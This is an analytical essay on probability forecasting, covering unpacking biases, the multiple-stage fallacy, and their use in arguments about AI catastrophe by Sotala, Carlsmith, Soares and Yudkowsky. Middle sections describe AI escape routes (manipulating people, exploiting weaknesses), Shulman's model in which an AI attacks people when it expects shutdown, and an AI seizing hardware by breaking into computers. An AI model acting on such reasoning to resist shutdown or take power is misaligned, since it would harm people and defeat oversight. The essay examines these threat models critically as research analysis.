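The two studies suggest that listing the routes to an outcome corrects a bias. But the correct figures in the fault-tree study came from other people's answers, and those people may have been wrong about cars too. The study shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was nearer the truth. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more importance when they saw it split into two, even though splitting a cause doesn't make it more common.

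Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general explanation of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory, the judged probability that a hypothesis H is true, and that its alternative A is false, is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s is the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. Listing the cases that a description covers usually increases its support. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking.

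Suppose someone is judging how an unknown person died. If "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" a support of 4, the judged probability of a natural death is 6/10, or 60 per cent. If rewording "natural causes" as "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" raises its support to 9, the judged probability rises to 9/13, or 69 per cent, although the question is the same. Unpacking "unnatural causes" into accidents, murder and suicide would lower it.

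Tversky and Koehler tested whether people's estimates add up to more than 100 per cent because people take the mention of a cause as a hint that it is important. They asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent, although people had no reason to think that the researchers had chosen the digit as a hint.

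Doctors make the same mistake. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports a study of 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who were asked about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list, which also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. On the short list, "none of the above" got an average of 50 per cent. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities but got 69 per cent in total. Gastroenteritis got 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one.

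The longer list may have helped these doctors by reminding them of illnesses they had overlooked. That explanation doesn't work for another of the experiments, in which 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each doctor judged the probability of only one of four outcomes. On average, they gave 14 per cent to dying in hospital, 26 per cent to leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55 per cent to living between one and ten years, and 69 per cent to living more than ten years. These outcomes cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, but the averages added up to 164. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

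The error disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, half judged the probability that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half judged the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78 and 21 per cent, which add up to 99. So people overestimate a specific possibility when it has several alternatives that nobody has spelled out, not simply whenever a researcher asks about it.

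Whether a list of routes corrects a bias or creates one therefore depends partly on how people use it. People who only form a general impression of the list will probably stay too close to the probability of a single route, as Bar-Hillel's subjects did. If they instead estimate each route's probability and combine the estimates correctly, their total may well be too high, because any inflation in the estimates carries over into the total.

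Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For a forecaster, this means also listing the ways the outcome could fail to happen, because six detailed routes to a disaster will look more probable than they should beside a single entry for "no disaster".

### Sotala's scenarios of AI catastrophe

Kaj Sotala makes an unusually thorough disjunctive argument in his 2018 book chapter "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk". He wanted to replace the single story in most earlier discussions, in which a research group builds an AI with general intelligence, and the AI becomes far more intelligent than people, escapes and takes over the world.

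Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, agrees with critics that such a story is very specific and has many "burdensome details", and worries that concentrating on it makes us miss other dangers. The chapter, which appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), describes how critics often reject one premise of the story and then discard the whole case for AI risk. A list of alternatives lets readers check whether the case depends on that premise.

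Sotala sorts the alternatives under several headings. The table simplifies three of them.

| Heading | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| How AI becomes powerful enough | One AI rapidly gains power through more hardware, faster thinking or better thinking; many AIs do so together; an AI becomes good enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare, manipulating people or some other dangerous skill; people gradually hand over power |
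| How AI becomes able to act on its own | It escapes by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness; its owners release it for profit, for criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or because they trust it; it stays confined, but people always follow its advice |
| When AI turns against people | At anything from a very low to a very high level of ability, depending on its goals and situation |

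A scenario combines one alternative from each heading, and Sotala also varies the number of AIs and how much power they gain. The classic story is one combination. In another, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are profitable, until nobody can easily take the decisions back. In a third, many weak AIs attack despite poor odds because each expects a stronger rival to act first. In a fourth, Google follows the recommendations of an AI that officially only gives advice, and becomes too powerful to stop.

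The alternatives under each heading are disjunctive, but a catastrophe requires something from every heading. Such mixed structures are common, according to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The entry cites a model by Joseph Carlsmith, in which several conditions must all hold for an AI catastrophe, and one by Nate Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough. Its example of a mixed structure is a disaster that happens if two conditions both hold, or if a third one does. If the three are independent and have probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent respectively, the probability of the disaster is 28 per cent. Finding more alternatives under one of Sotala's headings makes that part of the scenario more likely, but not the other parts.

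Some of the alternatives are closely connected. The three ways for a single AI to gain power rapidly are a good example:

- In a "hardware overhang", computers become powerful enough for general AI before anyone has the software. A new algorithm could then suddenly run thousands or millions of AIs.
- In a "speed explosion", AIs design faster hardware, which lets them design the next generation sooner.
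- In an "intelligence explosion", an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still.

Sotala points out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that these three routes are not mutually exclusive and that each could help bring about another. All three also require somebody to develop general AI. Adding their probabilities would count the same futures more than once, and the formula for independent routes would probably also give too high a figure.

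A gradual transfer of power is less closely tied to these three. It requires only that machines keep getting cheaper and better at people's jobs and that employers keep using them, so someone who rejects every argument for a rapid takeoff could still find it plausible. Similarly, a company might release an AI to make money even if it had a perfectly secure way to confine the AI. These alternatives add more to the argument than another version of the intelligence explosion would.

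A shared cause can also connect alternatives under different headings. The ability to manipulate people, for example, appears both as a source of power and as a way to escape. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI becomes so good at manipulation that this skill alone would let it escape and make it dangerous. Treating the two steps as independent would give 20 per cent times 20 per cent, or 4 per cent, but the correct figure is 20 per cent because the same skill accounts for both. So, for fixed individual probabilities, a shared cause makes it less likely that at least one of several routes works but more likely that several required steps all succeed.

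The most important shared cause is the AI's values. Sotala divides the usual argument for AI risk into a claim that AI could become capable of great harm and a claim that it might act on values that conflict with ours. He looks for different ways the first claim could be true and leaves a full analysis of the second to others. He also sets aside harm that a cooperative AI causes by accident. Nearly all of his scenarios therefore depend on an AI with a reason to act against people. If the chance of building such an AI were 30 per cent, the combined probability of those scenarios could not exceed 30 per cent, however many ways AI could become powerful.

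Sotala recognizes that the two claims can't be completely separated, because an AI's values affect how powerful it must be before attacking makes sense. He uses a simple model by Carl Shulman, in which a rational AI attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

Here P is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and U is how much it values each result. Suppose it values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 20. It will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If it expects people to shut it down even when it cooperates, cooperation might be worth only 5, and a chance above 5 per cent would be enough for it to attack. A change in an AI's goals or prospects can therefore make many routes more dangerous at once.

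The scenarios also lead to different outcomes. Sotala distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would allow an AI to dominate the world completely, from a major advantage, which would allow it to cause a global catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. Some of his scenarios involve only a major advantage, and in the one about desperate attacks, society eventually contains the AIs. These scenarios count towards the probability of a catastrophe but not of a permanent takeover. A disjunctive argument can easily be misleading if its author lists routes to the broader outcome and then draws a conclusion about the narrower one.

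Sotala's practical lesson is that blocking one route isn't enough if others remain open, which holds without assigning any probabilities. An engineer who tests an AI's confinement but ignores the commercial pressure to release it has missed one of those routes. A list of routes helps people notice such gaps even if some of the routes are improbable. But using the list to show that catastrophe is likely requires a probability for each route and some account of how the routes are related.

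### When small overestimates accumulate

Because a disjunction combines many probabilities, small errors in the same direction can add up to a large one. Suppose there are 100 independent routes to an outcome, each with a true probability of 0.1 per cent. The chance that at least one works is about 10 per cent. If a forecaster is reluctant to go below 1 per cent and gives each route that figure, the combined estimate rises to 63 per cent, even though neither it nor any of the individual estimates looks unreasonable.

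A forecaster can make an outcome look too probable by splitting it into many routes and rating each slightly too high. One critic of disjunctive arguments calls this a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", after the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster makes an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each too low a conditional probability. Most people find a moderate probability for any one route believable, so they may not notice how much the small errors raise the total.

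This worry is more serious because experiments on unpacking show that people tend to overestimate possibilities that are listed separately. The number of entries is also partly up to the author. Sotala could have listed criminals and terrorists as two separate reasons for releasing an AI without changing the actual risk. But if the author gives each new entry its own figure without lowering the old ones, the total rises. One way to check for this is to merge the entries into a few broad routes, estimate those afresh, and see whether the total changes much.

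The critic adds that forecasters rarely do the calculation openly, since there may be too many routes to list. More often, someone just says that the case for an outcome "is disjunctive", and the listener's overestimate goes unstated. That makes it hard to tell how often the fallacy occurs or how large the errors are.

The critic also accepts that the objection applies only if the author or the audience has overestimated the probabilities of the individual routes, so a long list is not a mistake in itself. For example, the Virginia lottery consortium could safely add up millions of tiny probabilities because the lottery's rules fixed each one exactly.

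## Splitting a forecast into steps that must all happen

Conjunctive forecasts tend to go wrong in the opposite direction, by making an outcome look too improbable. The correct way to multiply the probabilities of their steps is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(B | A) is the probability of B if A has happened. The rule is exact because P(B | A) is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B), and multiplying that by P(C | A and B) gives P(A and B and C) in the same way. This works for any number of steps, whether or not they depend on one another.

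Leaving out the conditions can change the answer a great deal. If all five routes in the earlier example with a shared cause must now work, multiplying their overall chances of 20 per cent each gives 0.03 per cent. But once the first has worked, the cause must be present, so each of the other four has a 40 per cent chance. The correct product is 0.2 × 0.4⁴, or 0.5 per cent, which is sixteen times as large.

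### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". It listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination for president: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance of clearing each one. Six such chances multiply to 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent, and Silver put Trump's overall chance at 2 per cent. FiveThirtyEight compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, whom Morris (2016) calls flimsy candidates from earlier years. A month later Silver's estimate was "about 5 percent", according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, but Trump went on to win the nomination.

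Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in March 2016, when Trump had passed the first four stages and prediction markets gave him a 74 per cent chance of the nomination. Giving each of the two remaining stages a 50 per cent chance would have put his chance at 25 per cent. Yudkowsky thought a low initial forecast might have been reasonable, but he saw the reasoning behind this one as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He described three errors that usually contribute to it.

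His main complaint was that forecasters fail to condition each step on the earlier ones. He suspected that Silver had judged Trump's chances in the later contests by what he thought of Trump in August, not by what he would think after watching Trump win the earlier ones. Even people who know the chain rule find this adjustment hard, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than seeing one.

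A made-up model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in August there was a 15 per cent chance that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he looked, with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of the six stages. Otherwise, his chance at each stage was 40 per cent. His overall chance of passing the first stage is then 48 per cent, almost the same as Silver's figure. Each stage he passes is evidence that he is the stronger kind of candidate, so his chance rises to 56 per cent at the second stage, then to 67, 79, 87 and 91 per cent. Multiplying all six shows that, as of August, he had an 11 per cent chance of the nomination. Once he has passed four stages, that chance is 79 per cent, close to the markets' figure.

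Forecasters also forget that there may be more than one way to reach the outcome, so some of the listed steps may be optional. Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much to Silver's forecast, although Trump did win enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention.

The remaining error is a tendency to avoid extreme probabilities. A long enough list of steps will then bring the probability of any outcome close to zero, and a sceptic who wants that result will be tempted to add more steps. To get the markets' 74 per cent from two stages, a forecaster has to assign about 90 per cent to the delegates and 80 per cent to the convention. Yudkowsky points out that these figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up, especially to readers who had learned that people's 90 per cent predictions often fail.

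When a forecast is split into many steps, a small error at each step can produce a large error in the total. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 0.9, and somebody presents it as 24 steps that must all succeed. If each step is given 0.95, which seems generous, the total is only about 0.29. To reach 0.9, each step needs a conditional probability of about 0.996. That is about one failure in 230 tries instead of one in 20, a difference few people can feel.

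In his May 2016 post-mortem, Silver admitted to "a big mistake" and said that the early forecasts hadn't come from a statistical model, as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports. In a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2 or 5 per cent had been too low, but 10 or 15 per cent would have been entirely appropriate.

We can't tell from Trump's victory which figure was right, because it would have been a surprise at 12 per cent too. The gap between 25 and 74 per cent in March is better evidence against Silver's reasoning, but it isn't conclusive. Silver's figures covered every way Trump might have passed four stages, including narrowly, whereas market prices reflected how he had actually passed them.

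### Is multiplying a fallacy?

Yudkowsky said he had never used this style of reasoning and advised others not to use it. He called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman had listed roughly 30 things that could go wrong with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

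Kaufman replied within days, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made all his probabilities conditional and had said so in a footnote. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society hadn't collapsed first. He had left out alternative routes because he saw only one likely path to revival, which was to scan the brain and run it on a computer. He put the chance of reviving the body itself at under 0.1 per cent. He also denied being a motivated sceptic, since he had set a threshold before calculating and would have signed up if the answer had been above it.

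He conceded more on middling probabilities. His first version had so many entries for "other" problems that these alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure. He had fixed this in a later version, but Yudkowsky still objected.

One reader of the exchange defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3 per cent chance that freezing somebody and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the cause would probably be something that also made most of the later problems less likely, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Working out such effects for 30 entries is very hard, and the reader doubted that Kaufman had done it. This objection seems right, and it applies to honest forecasters as much as to biased ones.

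Kaufman argued that the method still works well in general. Businesses use it to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, multiplying together the shares who get through each step. In his experience, this works much better than guessing the final rate directly. Another commenter recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, broke questions down like this all the time.

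The website example works partly because the business can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, so the figures are already conditional. Silver had no such data for candidates like Trump who had survived four stages. The method is safer when there are data on each step than when the forecast is about a one-off event that nobody has seen reach the later steps.

Several commenters objected to the word "fallacy" because it implies that breaking a forecast into stages is wrong, when the actual mistakes are in the numbers people put in or in treating optional steps as required. They worried that critics would use the label instead of finding a mistake. Avoiding multiplication can also lead to errors, because people who judge a series of events by feel tend to overestimate the chance that all of them will happen, as Maya Bar-Hillel's gambling experiments suggested.

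### Writing the same forecast both ways

If any one of several routes leads to a disaster, people avoid it only by blocking every route. The disaster therefore happens exactly when not every safeguard holds, an equivalence known as De Morgan's law. The 67 per cent chance that at least one of five independent routes works is also the chance that at least one of the five safeguards fails.

*Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a post on LessWrong, describes a supermarket purchase in two ways. Mary will buy something if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine. She will also buy something only if she has money, needs something, and finds the shop open. The purchase sounds more likely under the first description. But hunger, thirst and the missing coffee machine are all ways of needing something, so the first list covers only one of the three conditions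 in the second. Adding more things Mary might need doesn't make her more likely to have money or find the shop open.

The post's author suspected that disjunctive arguments for AI risk leave out requirements of this kind, such as an AI being able to improve itself explosively. A reader replied that the question in the title was a false dichotomy, because any such claim can logically be written in either form.

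A forecast can list either the steps needed for a disaster or the steps needed to avoid it. Logic allows both forms, but the choice affects the numbers that people produce. A forecaster who feels unsure about six steps might give each one 50 per cent. If the disaster requires all six, its probability comes out at about 2 per cent. If avoiding the disaster requires all six, the probability of disaster comes out at about 98 per cent, even though the forecaster is just as unsure about each step.

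### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the conjunctive form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the risk that AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here means an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. The argument has six premises, and the probability of each one assumes that all the earlier ones are true. Nate Soares later gave his own quick probability estimates for the same six premises.

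| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than attractive-looking ones that will | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
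| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith told readers to hold these numbers lightly. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate above 10 per cent.

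He also warned of three problems with the method. People may not fully assume the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones, they may avoid very high probabilities, and the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. Because of the last problem, he treated the product as a lower bound and considered adding a percentage point or two. However, he pointed out that using fewer premises can hide requirements that a longer argument would reveal.

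As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. These also multiply to about 5 per cent. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he had tried to keep all his figures consistent with one another.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argued that the 5 per cent might come mostly from the form of the argument. Somebody who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give about 1.5 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent, and 5 per cent is between the two. Soares found a similar but smaller effect in his own answers. He got 77 per cent from the three-premise version and 69 per cent from the six-premise one, and believed both were too low.

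Those eight points are small compared with the gap between 69 and 5 per cent. Most of that gap comes from two premises, about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether serious damage would grow into a complete loss of human power. Using Soares's figures for these two alone would raise Carlsmith's total from 5 to 27 per cent. Soares had reasons for those figures unrelated to multiplication. For example, he thought an AI was unlikely to be both powerful enough to do a trillion dollars of damage and too weak to kill everyone.

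Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a case for survival, with a probability of about 95 per cent. Soares replied that this did not check the original estimate, because humanity survives in that version if any one of the premises fails, which makes it the same calculation. He wanted a list of things that survival requires, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes safety seriously. If these had probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent respectively, the chance of survival would be 22.5 per cent.

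Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three conditions. If it had a 30 per cent chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, and were certain to survive when all three held, its total chance of survival would be 46 per cent instead of 22.5. Soares's version therefore also has to assume that the listed conditions are necessary.

Carlsmith also argued that some claims really do have more separate parts than others. Multiplying probabilities makes sense for a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Where one underlying factor drives several steps, he recommended making that factor a separate premise. For the 2016 nomination, it might be that Trump was a very effective campaigner. The made-up model of Trump's chances above does this. The advice is useful because it is much easier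 to estimate how likely Trump is to be a strong candidate than to work out how surprised one would be after each of his victories.

### Soares's list of what must go right

In July 2022 Soares published the kind of list he had asked Carlsmith for. Its subject is AGI, or artificial general intelligence, and he put the chance that AGI would bring ruin within our lifetimes at over 90 per cent. This is the model that *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classes as disjunctive, but Soares wrote it as a list of things that must go right, under three headings:

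- **The state of the world.** There must be some way to use early AGI to prevent a disaster, a leading organization must know of it and accept it, and that organization must have enough time. Governments must not get in the way.
- **The technical work.** Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and must do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- **The organizations.** Managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and staff must not leak the technology or split into rival groups.

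Soares anticipated the charge that he was committing the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, making survival look improbable by listing many requirements. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, mainly through human competence, since a civilization that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. So, he wrote, adding more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

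Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity is highly competent and has a 99 per cent chance of meeting each of 16 conditions. Otherwise, it has a 50 per cent chance of meeting each one. Its overall chance of meeting any one condition is about 55 per cent, and multiplying that figure by itself 16 times over gives 0.007 per cent. The correct chance of meeting all 16 is 8.5 per cent, almost all of it from the competent case. Doubling the list to 32 conditions lowers it only to 7.2 per cent. The chance still falls as conditions are added, because even a competent civilization might fail at one, but it remains far higher than the figure from simple multiplication.

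This answers the charge, but it also means that the length of the list does little to support Soares's pessimism. His forecast depends mainly on the judgement that humanity is unlikely to become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else. He supported this with the American response to COVID-19, in which the government blocked private testing and seized protective equipment that states had bought. In their earlier exchange, Carlsmith had found the pandemic example fairly compelling but also suggested looking at how countries reacted to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

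A long list of requirements can mislead even when every entry is correct. Programs now turn text into pictures people enjoy, but a sceptic could once have argued that none ever would, because it would have to get hands, birds, colours and composition right and would surely fail at one of them. The sceptic would have been wrong because these were never independent problems. Somebody who argues that two dozen things will change once an AI is too powerful to correct, and that engineers can't be ready for all of them, needs to explain why those changes are more independent than drawing hands and drawing birds.

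Soares also accepted that good performance on some conditions could make up for failure on others, and that humanity might avoid the problem altogether, for example by learning to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. One commenter objected that the model assumes an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in defeating humanity. A step that the disaster itself requires is easy to overlook when listing what must go right. Carlsmith makes this step a separate premise and gives it a probability of 40 per cent.

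### Evidence from Carlsmith's reviewers

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) looks for signs that forecasters underestimate how closely steps are connected. It uses the published reviews of Carlsmith's report, in which reviewers gave their own probabilities for his premises. It converts each probability to log-odds, a scale that spreads out figures near 0 and 100 per cent, and calculates how strongly the answers to each pair of premises are correlated. The correlations were mostly positive, so reviewers who gave a high probability for one premise tended to give high probabilities for others.

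One reason the author suggested is that someone who expects sudden jumps in technology may think both that AI will be hard to make safe and that a failure will quickly get out of control. Another is that someone who thinks incentives are powerful may expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to use them.

A simple significance test favoured the pattern, but the author said readers should put almost no trust in it. It covered fewer than a dozen people, the author had to leave one out and adjust another's figures, and the test assumed that the correlations were independent when they weren't. A more basic problem is that a group of optimists and pessimists would produce positive correlations even if each of them had conditioned perfectly. The pattern therefore shows that a general outlook influences many answers, but not that the answers are wrong.

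The post puts more weight on an argument about disagreement. A trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then on Walmart, then on Pfizer should hesitate before betting against it on Boeing, even if the reasons for each bet were unrelated. Similarly, someone who wrongly doubted the first three steps of another person's prediction should trust that person more on the fourth, even without understanding why they were right. Carlsmith had made a similar point to Soares. He saw little direct connection between how soon AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe, but thought both questions bear on whether the same pessimists are right in general.

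Later in 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment published the answers of a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. Their median figures for Carlsmith's six premises were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent, which multiply to about 0.2 per cent. Their median figure for all six together was 1 per cent, about five times as high. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce a gap in that direction, although the median of many people's products can differ from the product of their medians even when each person is consistent. The superforecasters did not avoid extreme figures, and their low total came largely from the 5 per cent they gave to the premise that damage from AI would grow into a permanent loss of human power. Soares had given that premise 95 per cent.

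## Takeoff speeds: are human timescales a narrow target?

Soares and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether damage from AI would grow until people had permanently lost power. That could happen if takeoff is too fast for anyone to respond. In 2008, Yudkowsky made the antiprediction that takeoff will probably last either less than a week or more than a century. He got those limits by counting the operations of a computer processor.

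### From processor operations to weeks

A 2 GHz processor performs two billion operations a second, one after another. That comes to about 1.2 × 10^15 operations in a week and 6.3 × 10^18 in a century, which *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* rounds to 10^15 and 10^19. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Some AI improves itself from below human ability to far above it. AIs that stall on the way don't count.
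2. Nobody knows how many sequential operations this takes, and the number could lie anywhere across a huge range of powers of ten.
3. The band from 10^15 to 10^19 covers only four powers of ten, so the number is probably outside it.
4. Takeoff therefore takes less than a week or more than a century.
5. An AI that needs more than a century will lose to another AI that needs less time, which leaves a takeoff of less than a week.

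According to Yudkowsky, the conclusion sounds strange because people's brains run at about 200 cycles a second, so weeks and years seem to us like the natural length for things to take. Nothing about a processor makes those durations special. A week earlier, while discussing hard takeoff (another name for foom) with his readers, he wrote that the analysis amounts only to the claim that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". He compared this to temperature, since people can live only in a narrow range and most of the universe is much hotter or colder.

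The share of the scale that human timescales cover depends on the scale's limits. The table starts with Yudkowsky's limits, followed by narrower ones. In each case, probability is spread evenly over powers of ten.

| Shortest and longest possible takeoff | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to the age of the universe | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| 1 second to 1,000 years | 55% | 35% | 10% |
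| 1 hour to 1,000 years | 32% | 54% | 14% |
| 1 day to 1,000 years | 15% | 67% | 18% |

With Yudkowsky's limits, the antiprediction has a 94 per cent chance of being right. If takeoff must last at least a second and at most a thousand years, the chance falls to 65 per cent, which is not a safe bet. If it must last at least an hour, "a week to a century" becomes the most likely of the three ranges. So the claim needs a reason to think that takeoff could be over in seconds or less, and Yudkowsky's post doesn't give one. He called this version naive, though, and offered it mainly to illustrate what an antiprediction is.

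### Why a faster AI might arrive first

The claim that a slow AI will lose to a faster one is a separate argument. It relies on a selection effect, since the first of several takeoffs to happen is usually faster than a typical one.

Suppose that several AI projects start together and that their takeoff lengths are independent. If probability is spread evenly over powers of ten between a second and a thousand years, a single project has a 55 per cent chance of finishing within a week. With five projects, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one will. Under these assumptions, competition makes a fast takeoff much more likely, and it would do so even if the middle range were wide.

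The result is very different if probability is spread evenly over years. A single project then has about one chance in 52,000 of finishing within a week. With 20 projects, the first to finish has a 0.04 per cent chance of taking less than a week and an 88 per cent chance of taking between a week and a century. Competition therefore makes takeoff likely to fall in the range that the antiprediction excludes.

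The projects also have to be fairly independent. If one AI is slow because it has to wait for experiments, its rivals will probably have to wait too, so there may be no faster one. Starting dates matter as well, since an AI that needs two years can beat one that needs a week if it starts three years earlier.

Yudkowsky's wider case didn't depend on human timescales being a narrow target. He told Hanson that his argument would be just as strong if takeoff lasted two years, which is well within the supposedly narrow range.

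### Three ways takeoff could be fast

The rest of the case came from the three arguments he thought would fit on a T-shirt, about computers doing research, chimpanzee brains, and sudden gains in hardware. Each involves a different mechanism.

The argument about research is that improvements feed back into the thing producing them. If researchers of fixed ability improve a technology at a steady rate m, progress is a straight line, y = mt. If the technology does the research itself, the rate of improvement depends on how good it already is:

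dy/dt = my

The solution is exponential growth, y = e^(mt), like savings with the interest reinvested. A real AI would have several such loops feeding each other. Yudkowsky expected the combination either to stall or to explode, because smooth growth at a human pace would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

The chimpanzee argument is that a few final changes to a mind can make an enormous difference. Human and chimpanzee brains are anatomically similar, but only humans build cities. Yudkowsky considered this only mildly suggestive, because the two lineages split long enough ago for many complex changes to accumulate.

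The hardware argument is that a program can spread quickly to more computers. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold over five million years, whereas an AI could expand onto thousands of times as much hardware in minutes by renting computers or breaking into them. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that needs fifty more years to make its planned improvements. With far more computing power, it might finish them quickly, and it would also have more hardware for each later improvement. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself.

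These are reasons to think that takeoff could be fast, but none of them shows how long it would take. One reader pointed out that m in the equation above can have any value and that no special value separates slow growth from fast. Ability doubles every 14 years if m is 0.05 a year, and every five days if m is 50 a year. The feedback loop is the same in both cases, so we would need a measurement or a theory of m to know which to expect.

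### Objections at the time

The reader who complained that Yudkowsky kept turning "possible" into "inevitable" saw a second mistake of the same kind. Some readers had suggested that AI might reach the level of a human genius at a human pace. Yudkowsky answered that AI must eventually improve much faster than that. Both could be true, so his answer didn't settle how quickly AI would reach that level.

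In an earlier thread, the same reader had asked how Yudkowsky could rule out six months when he had said that nobody could calculate the course of a hard takeoff. He replied that these were different problems, just as predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is much harder than estimating the size of the small region of space it would have to pass through to hit Earth later. The distinction is reasonable, but astronomers can calculate the size of that region because they know the laws of motion and how uncertain the asteroid's position is, and nobody had equivalent knowledge about takeoff.

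A reader objected to the hardware argument, writing that some dolphins have twice the brain volume of others without being massively more powerful. Brain size clearly isn't enough by itself, but Yudkowsky had said much the same. He thought that better "software" explained most of the human advantage and that evolution had enlarged the brain to make use of it.

A bet in the same thread shows how confident he was. A reader sent him $10, and he agreed to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the world survived somebody building a superintelligent AI without attending to whether its goals were safe. Ignoring interest, the bet is good only for someone who thinks the chance of having to pay is under 1 per cent. Hanson's estimate for a single AI suddenly taking over the world was also under 1 per cent. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because AI could destroy the world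 slowly or never become superintelligent, but the two men clearly drew different conclusions from the same list of possibilities.

### Waiting for chips and training runs

The most substantial objection came from a reader, who noted that people would do all the work of improving AI for many years, and that even a very intelligent AI would at first rely on the human economy to make its parts. If so, the number of processor operations doesn't determine how long takeoff lasts.

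*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, gives rough estimates of the delays. It distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or (with robots) builds more chip factories. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

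| Feedback loop | Main delay | Further room to improve effective compute | Chance that progress keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 13 powers of ten | 50% |
| Chip technology | many months to produce a stock of new chips | 6 powers of ten | 75% |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 5 powers of ten | 90% |

The percentages are cumulative, so the 75 per cent covers software and chip technology together, and the 90 per cent covers all three loops. They leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

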